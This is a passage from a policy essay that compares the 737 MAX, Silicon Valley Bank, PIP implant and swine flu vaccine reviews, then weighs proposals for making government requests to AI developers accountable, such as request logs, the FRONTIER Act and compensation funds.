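The attack on the hospital chain is invented, but reviewers in other fields have missed real dangers. Four of those failures are documented well enough to show who paid, who lost a job and what investigators could find out. The reviewers were an aviation regulator, a bank supervisor, a private certification company and the federal health officials behind a vaccination campaign.

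### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX went through a formal review, since no airline could fly it until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified it. The FAA has long let manufacturers' own employees do some of the checking on its behalf, and on the MAX it let them do most of it. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the plane.

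The MAX had new software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and automatically pushed the plane's nose down in certain conditions. False readings from that sensor set off MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control, first off Indonesia in October 2018 and again in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA knew about MCAS but lacked important information about it. Boeing made the system more powerful during development, and AIN (2020), an aviation trade publication, reported that the agency's flight test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. Boeing delivered its formal safety assessments more than four years into a five-year process. FAA managers told investigators that this timing was not unusual. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result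 "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test, and no rule required it to.

An audit by the Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House staff blamed both Boeing and the FAA, and thought the rules were flawed because two planes that complied with them had crashed.

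Boeing accepted responsibility for both 737 Max crashes and settled most of the lawsuits, according to PBS, so the few trials have been about how much it owed. One jury awarded $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant (Flying, *Jury Awards $28 Million to Family of 737 Max Crash Victim*). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Boeing må betale millionerstatning til etterlatte etter flystyrt* lists two more awards in 2026, of $49.5 million in May and $29 million in August. At the August trial, a widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, heard Boeing admit full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*).

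In the criminal case, the Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA. It agreed to defer prosecution in return for about $2.5 billion, most of it for airlines. When families objected that nobody had consulted them, prosecutors replied that the FAA was a "crime victim" under federal law and the families were not (filing quoted in Michigan Public, 2022). In October 2022 a judge ruled that the families were crime victims too (Department of Justice, *United States v. The Boeing Company*).

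The department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, then made another deal in 2025, worth $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending (Fortune, 2025). Of this, $444.5 million was for the victims' beneficiaries, according to Flying's *Boeing Criminal Case Trial Canceled*. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (FlightGlobal). Some of the families appealed and lost, according to their lawyers (Clifford Law Offices, *Victims of Boeing Crash Lose Appeal in Federal Court*).

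In that case the government appeared as the party Boeing had deceived. That was fair but incomplete, because a fraud prosecution examines what the company hid much more than what the regulator failed to ask. An AI developer that knowingly lied to CAISI about a test could also face charges, because lying to federal officials about something important is a crime even in a voluntary review. Keeping quiet is usually different, because a developer in an informal review generally has no duty to volunteer what it knows, just as Boeing had no duty to volunteer the simulator result.

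The FAA appears to have paid the families nothing, though at least two took the first step toward suing it. Claims Journal (2019) reported that Samya Stumo's parents planned to file a claim, and KING 5 reported that another victim's family had filed one for hundreds of millions of dollars. The discretionary function exception, which protected the FAA in *Varig*, was an obvious obstacle.

The government has been more willing to accept liability when its own staff were operating something. After an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in January 2025, killing 67 people, the government admitted liability. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Admits Liability in Chopper-Jet Crash Over Potomac River* pointed to the FAA's failure to follow air traffic control procedure. Mistakes in directing an aircraft resemble careless driving much more than mistakes in certifying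 one do.

Few individuals suffered consequences over the 737 Max. Boeing's board fired its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. Prosecutors charged one person, Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. A judge dismissed one family's negligence claims against former chief executives because the complaint did not set out what they had known about the plane's safety (Chiem (2025), in *Boeing's Ex-CEOs, Suppliers Escape 737 Max Family's Claims*). No FAA official appears to have lost a job over the plane's certification.

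### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervision is more like the AI reviews, because most of it happens in private. Federal Reserve examiners inspect a bank and send it their findings, which the bank isn't allowed to publish. Silicon Valley Bank served technology startups, grew fast and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. It was then the second-biggest bank failure in American history.

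The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own conduct seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The Fed first blamed the bank's managers for failing to manage their risks, but it also found that its supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough about the problems they identified. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, roughly three times as many as similar banks. Fed staff had spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its risk management, but the bank collapsed before they delivered it.

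CAISI can't order a developer to do anything, but a reviewer with that power wouldn't necessarily do better. The Federal Reserve could have imposed a binding public order, yet its staff were still drafting a private agreement. Supervisors who rely on persuasion for years may find it hard to stop, partly because a public order could frighten depositors.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its shareholders lost nearly everything. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank accounts up to a limit, covered all deposits, including those above the limit. It first estimated its loss at about $20 billion, and later charged other banks a special fee to recover part of it. The bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, lost his job, and in January 2025 the FDIC sued him and other former executives and directors. Nobody at the Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, appears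 to have been dismissed.

Michael Barr, who led the review, said that the Federal Reserve's own supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action", as quoted in *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank* (Zahn, 2023). The Federal Reserve also released supervisory letters that it normally keeps secret, so outsiders could check some of his conclusions.

Still, Barr was judging a system he had run since July 2022. As KQED reported, the review also blamed rule changes adopted in 2019, under his predecessor Randal Quarles, and a cultural shift toward less assertive supervision. The rule changes are in the public record, but a cultural shift is harder to attribute to anyone. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, an anonymous post on bankregblog, described the review's most interesting conclusions as also "the most nebulous". If senior officials let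 examiners know that they should go easier on banks, without writing this down as policy, even an internal review with full access to the files would have trouble establishing who had decided it.

### PIP breast implants

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies certify many medical devices, and the manufacturer chooses and pays its certifier. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose the German company TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind, and its staff hid the evidence before the auditors' announced visits. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

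By then about 300,000 or more women in dozens of countries had PIP's implants. A British expert group reported in 2012 that they were two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands, though it found no evidence of a serious long-term threat to health. Many women had them surgically removed anyway. In 2013 a French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

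PIP was insolvent, so women sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. That year a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. German courts rejected a €40,000 claim by Elisabeth Schmitt, who had her PIP implants removed. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked PIP's invoices. The German appeal court reasoned that TÜV Rheinland's contract did not protect patients and that protecting them was not the purpose of its work, according to Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU*.

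The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, disagreed on the second point. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a certifier's involvement is meant to protect the people who use the device. But a certifier had no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine devices or read business records. Once there was evidence that a device might break the rules, the certifier had to investigate properly. The court left each country to decide when a certifier that failed in these duties must pay.

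Schmitt lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice later that year because the court found that nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason to be suspicious. In 2020 the same court accepted that certifiers can in principle owe damages to patients. In France, an appeal court reversed the Toulon ruling in 2015, but the country's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. A Paris appeal court then held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Women in both countries were suing over the same company's audits of the same factory, and some were still waiting for a resolution more than a decade after the fraud came to light.

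The White House Accord's independent auditors may raise the same problem. An auditor hired by an AI developer would not have the government's immunity, but a hospital would still have to persuade a court that the auditor owed it a duty. Under the rule in *Schmitt*, an auditor that had seen no warning signs could also argue that it had checked only what its contract required. Since that ruling, the EU has made unannounced audits of device makers compulsory.

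### The 1976 swine flu vaccine

In early 1976 a new strain of influenza killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Gerald Ford announced the campaign in March. Federal regulators tested and licensed the vaccine.

The manufacturers' insurers then refused to cover them, and the companies would not supply the vaccine without protection. In August, Congress passed a law that made the United States the defendant in their place. Anyone the vaccine injured could sue only the government, under any legal theory that state law would have allowed against the manufacturer, including strict liability. The law also set aside the discretionary function exception for claims based on what a manufacturer or vaccinator had done. The government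 could recover its costs from a company that had been negligent.

More than 40 million people received the vaccine in about 10 weeks, but the expected pandemic never came. Officials stopped the campaign in December after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis or death. Later research attributed about one extra case to every 100,000 vaccinations. Trials on a few thousand volunteers had almost no chance of detecting a risk that small.

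Injured people filed more than 4,000 claims, and the government eventually paid roughly $90 million. In 1978 it agreed that people with Guillain-Barré syndrome did not have to prove negligence, only that the vaccine had caused their illness. Many whose symptoms began months after the injection still lost because they could not prove this.

Joseph Califano, President Carter's health secretary, removed Sencer in 1977 and commissioned an independent study of the decision. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg of Harvard published it in 1978 as *The Swine Flu Affair*. They criticized officials for deciding too much at once, when the government could have made the vaccine in the spring and waited to see whether the virus spread before giving it to anyone. Sencer later defended his advice, arguing that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little.

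### Records, decision-makers and money

The table compares these cases with the request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6, as if that model had later caused serious harm.

| Case | Could investigators reconstruct what happened? | Was there a named decision-maker? | Who compensated the victims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Yes, from an estimated 600,000 pages and two dozen interviews | The FAA, though Boeing employees did most of the checking | Boeing |
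| Silicon Valley Bank | Mostly, from files that had been secret | The Federal Reserve, but no one person clearly chose to hold back | The deposit insurance fund, for depositors |
| PIP implants | Mostly, despite PIP's deception | TÜV Rheinland | PIP could not pay; courts disagreed about the certifier |
| Swine flu vaccine | Yes | Ford, on Sencer's recommendation | The United States, under a special law |
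| GPT-5.6 (hypothetical harm) | Doubtful | Disputed | Probably the developer, if anyone |

How formal a review was had the most effect on what records it left. Certification required Boeing and the FAA to exchange documents for five years, and Congress could demand those documents afterwards. Secrecy had less effect, since the Federal Reserve's examiners worked in private but still wrote down what they found. For GPT-5.6, a spoken request or go-ahead might have left no record.

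The comparison probably makes formal review look slightly better than it is. People study these cases because investigators were able to reconstruct them. If a reviewer approved something dangerous over the phone and left no trace, the case would not be on this list.

Having a name on a decision did less to make people answer for it than one might hope. Two company chiefs lost their jobs and Mas went to prison, but Sencer is the only public official in the four cases who was clearly removed over the failure. He had put his recommendation in writing and was the public face of the campaign, and a new administration could blame him without blaming itself. His is only one case, though, and nobody at the FAA lost a job over the agency's signature on the MAX certificate.

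Whether victims were compensated had very little to do with how formal the review was. The FAA's approval was highly formal, yet the government left the families to collect from Boeing. They could because Boeing was large enough to pay and eventually admitted responsibility. PIP's customers had the same kind of claim, but the company had no money. Bank depositors and people injured by the vaccine did better because Congress had arranged a source of payment before the harm occurred. If Congress replaced the informal AI reviews with a licensing system and changed nothing else, the hospital would probably have much better evidence after an attack, but no better chance of getting money from the government.

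### Where AI is different

None of these cases involved an attacker. A sensor failed, interest rates rose, a manufacturer cheated, and a vaccine had a rare side effect, so the argument about blame was mainly between the company and its reviewer. After the MAX crashes, some people tried to blame the pilots, but the House staff rejected this, partly because the pilots had thousands of hours of flying experience. A criminal who used a model to shut down a hospital would be a far more convincing person to blame than the pilots were. The developer and the officials could both blame him, and juries might reasonably agree.

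Recalls also work differently for AI models. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, and health officials could stop giving injections in a day. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can act even faster, as Anthropic did when it shut off Fable 5 within hours. But if someone steals the model's weights, or the developer has published them, copies can spread to thousands of machines that regulators can't reach, whereas they could find every 737 MAX.

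Classified tests would make a public inquiry harder. The House committee could print Boeing's internal emails, and the Federal Reserve could release its own letters. The NSA would have a much better reason to refuse to release its tests, because publishing one that a model failed might help attackers learn how to use the model. Members of Congress could still read the results in private, but the hospital and its patients would have to trust the members' account.

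Investigators of an AI attack would also lack a settled standard of safe performance. In the Boeing case, they could compare a pilot's 10-second reaction time with the four seconds that federal guidance assumed. Investigators could check whether PIP's silicone was the approved kind, and epidemiologists could compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones. There is no accepted limit on how often attempts to misuse a model may succeed. Even a classifier that stops almost every attempt, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5, may fail against an attacker who can try a thousand times. Investigators would have to decide which test results should have worried the testers before they could judge whether the testers had been careless.

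## Ways to make government requests answerable

The smallest available reform is for officials to write down what they ask a developer to do, which doesn't require a settled standard of AI safety. Larger reforms would give officials legal power over releases or set up a fund for victims. The reforms differ in who would be on record as having made the decision, who could challenge it, and who would compensate the hospital from the earlier examples after an attack.

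| Reform | Named decision-maker | Who could challenge the decision | Who would pay the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requests and a public log | The official who asked | The developer and perhaps its customers, if the law also lets them sue | The developer, if anyone |
| Reviews with a deadline and fixed outcomes | The reviewing agency | The developer, through an appeal | The developer, if anyone |
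| Legal power to restrict a model | The cabinet secretary who signs the order | The developer, in court | The developer, if anyone |
| Company-hired auditors | The developer's board | Probably nobody outside the company | The developer, possibly with the auditor |
| Published duties and fines, as in the EU | The European Commission | The developer, in the EU's courts | The developer, if anyone |
| Limited waiver of immunity | The agency at fault | The hospital, in a suit for damages | The developer and the United States |
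| Industry compensation fund | Perhaps nobody | The hospital, if the fund rejected its claim | AI developers as a group |

### A written record of requests

Congress could require any official who asks a developer to delay or limit a release to put the request in writing, with a reason and an end date. In an emergency, the official could phone first and write the next day. Agencies would log these requests and publish them after a delay. Security researchers already use a similar delay when they give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. If a jailbreak led to the request, the entry could stay secret until the developer had blocked the jailbreak.

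On September 9, advocacy groups urged Trump to release the framework that Protect Democracy is suing to obtain, in a letter organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Releasing the framework would let outsiders see what officials may ask for, but they would still need a log to learn which requests officials had made.

The JAWBONE Act, a bill before the Senate, would create a log for a related purpose. Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced it in June 2026. It targets officials who coerce broadcasters, online platforms or AI providers into changing speech. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) explained in its summary of the bill that people may struggle to prove such pressure because the government communicates with the companies in secret.

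The US Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) would make agencies report these communications, including spoken ones, to a central portal at least every 120 days. A public website would summarize each one and identify any request it contained, even an implied one. Officials could black out material that FOIA exempts, but they would have to mark the exemption and restore the text once the exemption no longer applied. The leaders of two congressional committees would see the full log at least once a year.

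The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the portal. It is one of the two offices that reportedly made the GPT-5.6 request, so it would be publishing summaries of its own conversations. Inspectors general would audit agencies' entries every two years, but White House offices don't have inspectors general. The log would also depend on officials reporting their own phone calls. Requiring developers to report the same contacts would help, because an auditor could then compare the two sets of records.

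It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the GPT-5.6 request. It prohibits coercion meant to cause a "content action", which for an AI system means changing the information it provides or limiting a content provider's interaction with it. Delaying a launch doesn't clearly fit either description. A customer left out of the preview could argue that officials had limited its interaction with the model, but it would also have to show that they had coerced OpenAI. The logging duty is somewhat broader because it also covers messages about "potential expression" from an AI system.

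The log would exclude classified messages, so even the committee leaders would not see them there. A request from the NSA to pause code-breaking research would probably never appear in it. Congress could close both gaps by requiring a record of any request about research or about a model's release date, customers or safeguards, and by sending the classified entries to the intelligence committees.

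The bill would also let people sue. It defines coercion as taking, threatening or implying an unfavorable action, and lists eight factors for courts to consider, three of which they already use. Others include whether the message was private, whether it led the company to act against its own policies, and whether the official said the message had no legal force. Officials might start adding that disclaimer to every email, but a developer would at least have it in writing.

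Anyone harmed by the coercion could seek damages from the agency or the official, and the government would normally pay a judgment against an employee. If the government asked a judge to dismiss the case, the judge could first allow 30 days of limited evidence gathering, with one extension of up to 30 more. That would help an excluded customer who suspected pressure but had no copy of the request, though not a hospital that complained officials had pressed the developer too little.

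In *The JAWBONE Act*, an article for the conservative think tank the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) called the bill a significant step that would not end officials' urge to censor. He noted that a plaintiff could win even if the official's pressure had failed. This matters for AI because a developer that refused a request would otherwise have the weakest claim.

### Reviews with a deadline and fixed outcomes

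A log records requests but doesn't limit them. Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, would limit the review itself. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. But she wants a maximum period for each review, after which the developer could release the model by default. If officials wanted to restrict it for longer, they would have to name a legal power that let them. Every review would end in one of five outcomes:

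1. The developer can proceed.
2. The developer can proceed under stated conditions.
3. The developer can deploy the model in a limited way.
4. The developer waits for a fixed period while officials gather more evidence.
5. The government restricts the model under a named legal authority.

Officials would give written reasons for each outcome, based on published standards, and the developer could appeal to another government authority. Under these rules, officials would have put the July green light for GPT-5.6 in writing and listed any of the "many changes" Altman mentioned that were conditions of release. The White House could still have said that OpenAI needed no permission, but its conclusion would have been on record.

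Officials could publish what triggers a review while keeping their tests classified. De Mooy compares this to export controls, under which the government for decades published a numerical threshold, such as the length of an encryption key, but kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, the threshold might be the amount of computing used in training. She considers that only a first screen, because later training can make a model more dangerous without using much computing power.

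Published standards that said testers "must" run a particular test would also expose the government to claims like the one in the polio vaccine case, so agency lawyers would probably push for softer wording.

Release by default has a weakness when reviewers are short of staff. CAISI might finish only half its tests before the deadline, and the developer could then tell customers that the government had its chance to object. The agency could prevent this by publishing a list of what it had not tested. De Mooy also proposes publishing yearly figures on the number of reviews, how long they took and how they ended. If agencies repeatedly failed to report, the program would expire unless Congress renewed it.

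The president could adopt most of this immediately by amending Executive Order 14409, though he or a later president could drop it just as quickly. A dependable right of appeal, particularly to a court, would need a statute.

### A legal power to restrict a model

Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, argues that Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict AI models. He would pair it with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would apply no matter which law the president relied on, and would cover open models too.

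A congressional override would be hard to arrange because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision just by voting against it. Congress has to pass a law, which the president can veto, so lifting a restriction that the president supported would usually take two-thirds of both chambers. Congress could avoid needing that majority by making restrictions expire after, say, 90 days unless it voted to extend them.

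#### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill on these points is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding.

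Each order would state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. A developer that violated an order could be penalized up to $10 million per violation per day.

In the Fable 5 episode, the Commerce Department's letter gave no details of its concern. An order under the bill would have had to explain it, and Anthropic could have asked for a hearing and gone to court. But Anthropic's models were offline for only 18 days, much less time than a provisional order can last, so the bill might not have brought them back any sooner.

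The Secretary would also have needed a more serious danger than a routine jailbreak. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The attack on the hospital chain, which caused a $300 million loss, would not qualify unless more than 50 patients were killed or seriously injured.

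For cyberweapons, the definition covers only help that is "not publicly available". Anthropic could have pointed out that other companies' models wrote the same exploit code, but that argument might have failed because the bill's separate exception for public information does not cover information available only from other AI models.

The summary calls these orders the "exclusive means" by which federal officials may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop the Commerce Department from using export controls for the same purpose, unless it gave a different reason. It would not clearly stop an official from asking for a restriction, because a request does not legally restrict anything, as the White House has pointed out.

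The bill would not create a way to pay victims, but it would leave generally applicable laws in place, so the hospital could presumably still sue the developer for negligence. It would stop states from adding their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risks. A blog post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, objects that this ban on state rules could survive even if a court struck down the federal duties, and suggests that one more sentence in the bill would fix the problem.

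#### Other bills, and their prospects

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the same day, addresses emergencies involving models that are already running. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model, for example after a loss of control. A company that ignored an order could owe up to $20 million a day, or up to $360 million over 18 days, the length of the Fable 5 shutdown. A cybersecurity agency within the department would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

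In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would share responsibility for the decision from the start, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary would act first and the developer would have to go to court. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part overriding state laws because its wording was "not precise enough".

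None of these bills seems close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will expire with the current Congress. Senate negotiators had been working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

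Senators have tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single colleague can block. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried it with what The Express Tribune called the AI Emergency Button Act (*US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). A Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

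### The White House Accord and its auditors

The administration has meanwhile asked companies to check themselves. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers of control:

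- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the reports.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), his adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Sacks apparently meant that the companies were promising to be careful, and nothing in the accord commits them to pay for harm.

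The companies have since agreed that by December 31 each will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before its auditor has examined anything.

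An auditor could also be held responsible. It has no government immunity, and it would presumably put its findings in writing. But under the accord it reports to the company's board, and the companies don't appear to have promised to publish the results, so a hospital harmed by a model might not see the audit until there was a lawsuit.

The audit could also leave the hospital with less money. Suppose the jury in the invented $300 million case moved 10 of the developer's 25 percentage points of fault to a careless auditor. Where each party owes only its own share, the developer would owe $45 million instead of $75 million, and the auditor would owe $30 million, which a small firm might not have.

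Auditors would have more to lose under the FRONTIER Act. The largest developers would have to hire a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department, and that organization would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The department would revoke the organization's license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections. The organization could keep the license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was to blame for not making it. This would give verification organizations a good reason to put warnings in writing, though some might protect themselves by warning about everything.

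The board committee may matter more than the auditor, because directors can owe their company money for ignoring a serious danger. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing shareholders sued the company's directors over their oversight of safety, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case. The money went to Boeing rather than to the victims' families.

On September 16, two weeks before the signing, ARI (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that audits should be mandatory and independent, and that the government should set the standards. Officials would then be responsible for the standards, and companies for meeting them. The accord lets the administration take credit for a safety program without having to defend any requirements.

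### Published duties in Europe and voluntary tests in Britain

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to what these groups want. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A published law sets out these duties, along with fines for developers of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. As adopted in 2024, the Act allowed the European Commission to begin enforcing these duties in August 2026.

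Under the EU AI Act, a developer can release a model without the Commission's approval, but the Commission can demand information, test the model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. If the Commission fines the developer, the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's highest court. The Commission can also start with informal talks, and if the developer offers to make changes, it can issue a decision that makes the offer binding. The American talks over GPT-5.6 included no step for making an offer binding.

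European victims don't receive the fines, so they still have to sue for compensation. The Act also doesn't cover national security, which remains the responsibility of member states. A French or German intelligence agency could therefore make a private request much like the NSA's.

Britain's AI Security Institute, like CAISI, tests models only with the developer's agreement. In a description of its approach published in 2024, the institute said that it does not certify models as safe and takes no responsibility for developers' release decisions. The White House made a similar point about GPT-5.6, but only after OpenAI had announced a green light.

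The institute also has little leverage. It can't impose export controls, and when OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly withheld new models from it in September, they don't seem to have suffered for it. That is fairly good evidence that the British tests really are voluntary. If companies can withhold models, Britain may learn about a dangerous one only when everyone else does.

### Paying the people who are injured

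Better records and published duties would help the hospital prove its case, but the government would remain immune. Congress could waive that immunity for a few kinds of failure, such as hiding a known danger from the developer, skipping a test that written rules required, or giving a clearance that contradicted the test results. Officials would stay protected when they made a difficult choice that turned out badly. Congress could also cap total damages to get the waiver passed.

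Classified evidence would still be a problem. In criminal cases, a judge can dismiss a charge if the government refuses to disclose secrets that the defendant needs. Congress could adapt that rule by telling judges to assume that a withheld test result would have helped the hospital's case. The government could then keep the result secret, but might have to pay damages.

A fund would avoid most of these arguments about fault. The best-known example is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because private companies would not build nuclear plants without a limit on what an accident could cost them. Each plant now carries about $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and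 Congress has promised only to consider further help.

Suppose the six companies that signed the accord had a similar arrangement, with $100 million in insurance each. After the $300 million attack, the developer's insurer would pay the first $100 million, and the six companies would split the rest, paying about $33 million each. For a $5 billion attack, each would owe more than $800 million. Nuclear owners spread the cost over more than 90 reactors, so an AI fund would need more members or a much larger layer of insurance.

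The source of a nuclear accident is also easier to identify than that of an AI-assisted cyberattack. A criminal might use three models, one of them a free Chinese model whose developer paid nothing into the fund. The law would have to define how much a member's model must have helped before the fund pays. Otherwise the fund could become general insurance against hacking.

Like other liability shields, a shared fund can weaken each company's reason to be careful, but it also gives companies a reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear companies set up an institute that inspects and rates every American plant. AI developers that had to pay for a rival's mistake might likewise insist on seeing that rival's test results.

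The original Price-Anderson Act also required the government to pay up to $500 million per accident, until Congress phased that out for commercial plants. An AI fund could include a smaller public share for models that officials had asked a developer to change, delay or limit. If the Treasury paid 20 percent, it would owe $60 million of the hospital's loss, and no trial would be needed to establish which official had said what. Officials could avoid the charge by making no requests, so Congress would have to set the share low enough not to discourage useful requests.

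### The case for keeping requests informal

Defenders of the present arrangement could point first to its speed. The GPT-5.6 review took about two weeks, and a formal hearing about the delay might have taken longer than that. Secrecy also protects people, because criminals could learn where to look from a notice that a model can break a certain kind of software. The officials who understand these tests work at the NSA and CAISI, and judges and most members of Congress could not easily replace them.

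The last argument is that licensing is hard to undo. A request for one model lapses when that model is released, but Congress seldom abolishes a licensing office. Large developers could adapt to such an office, but small ones might not. Tim Wu's defense of agency threats relies on a similar worry about locking in rules too early.

Officials should be able to act before a hearing when speed matters, but they should still keep a record, since an email takes only a few minutes to write. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue a provisional order without notice if the danger is too urgent to wait.

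De Mooy would classify the technical findings of each review but publish its existence, length and outcome. That works for a two-week delay to a chatbot, but some requests need more secrecy. In a case involving code-breaking, China could infer that an American company had found something just from learning that the NSA had asked for a pause. For requests like that, a confidential report to Congress and publication some years later may be the most that is safe.

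Testers' expertise gives judges a reason to defer to them about how dangerous a model is, but it gives the testers' superiors little reason to avoid signing their names.

The worry about licensing is the hardest to answer because a new legal power could make informal pressure worse. A Commerce Secretary who could suspend a model for 45 days might, like the FCC with its broadcast licenses, seldom need to use the power, and a developer would take "We would be uncomfortable with that" even more seriously than it does now. If Congress creates such a power, it should require a record of the informal requests that officials make to developers subject to that power.

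A log alone gives officials no new power, so even a firm opponent of licensing could support one. Its main drawback would be that government staff might speak less candidly. A CAISI engineer with a vague worry about a model might keep quiet if every remark went into a government database. Congress could mostly avoid that by limiting the log to what officials ask the developer to do, leaving out test results and technical advice.
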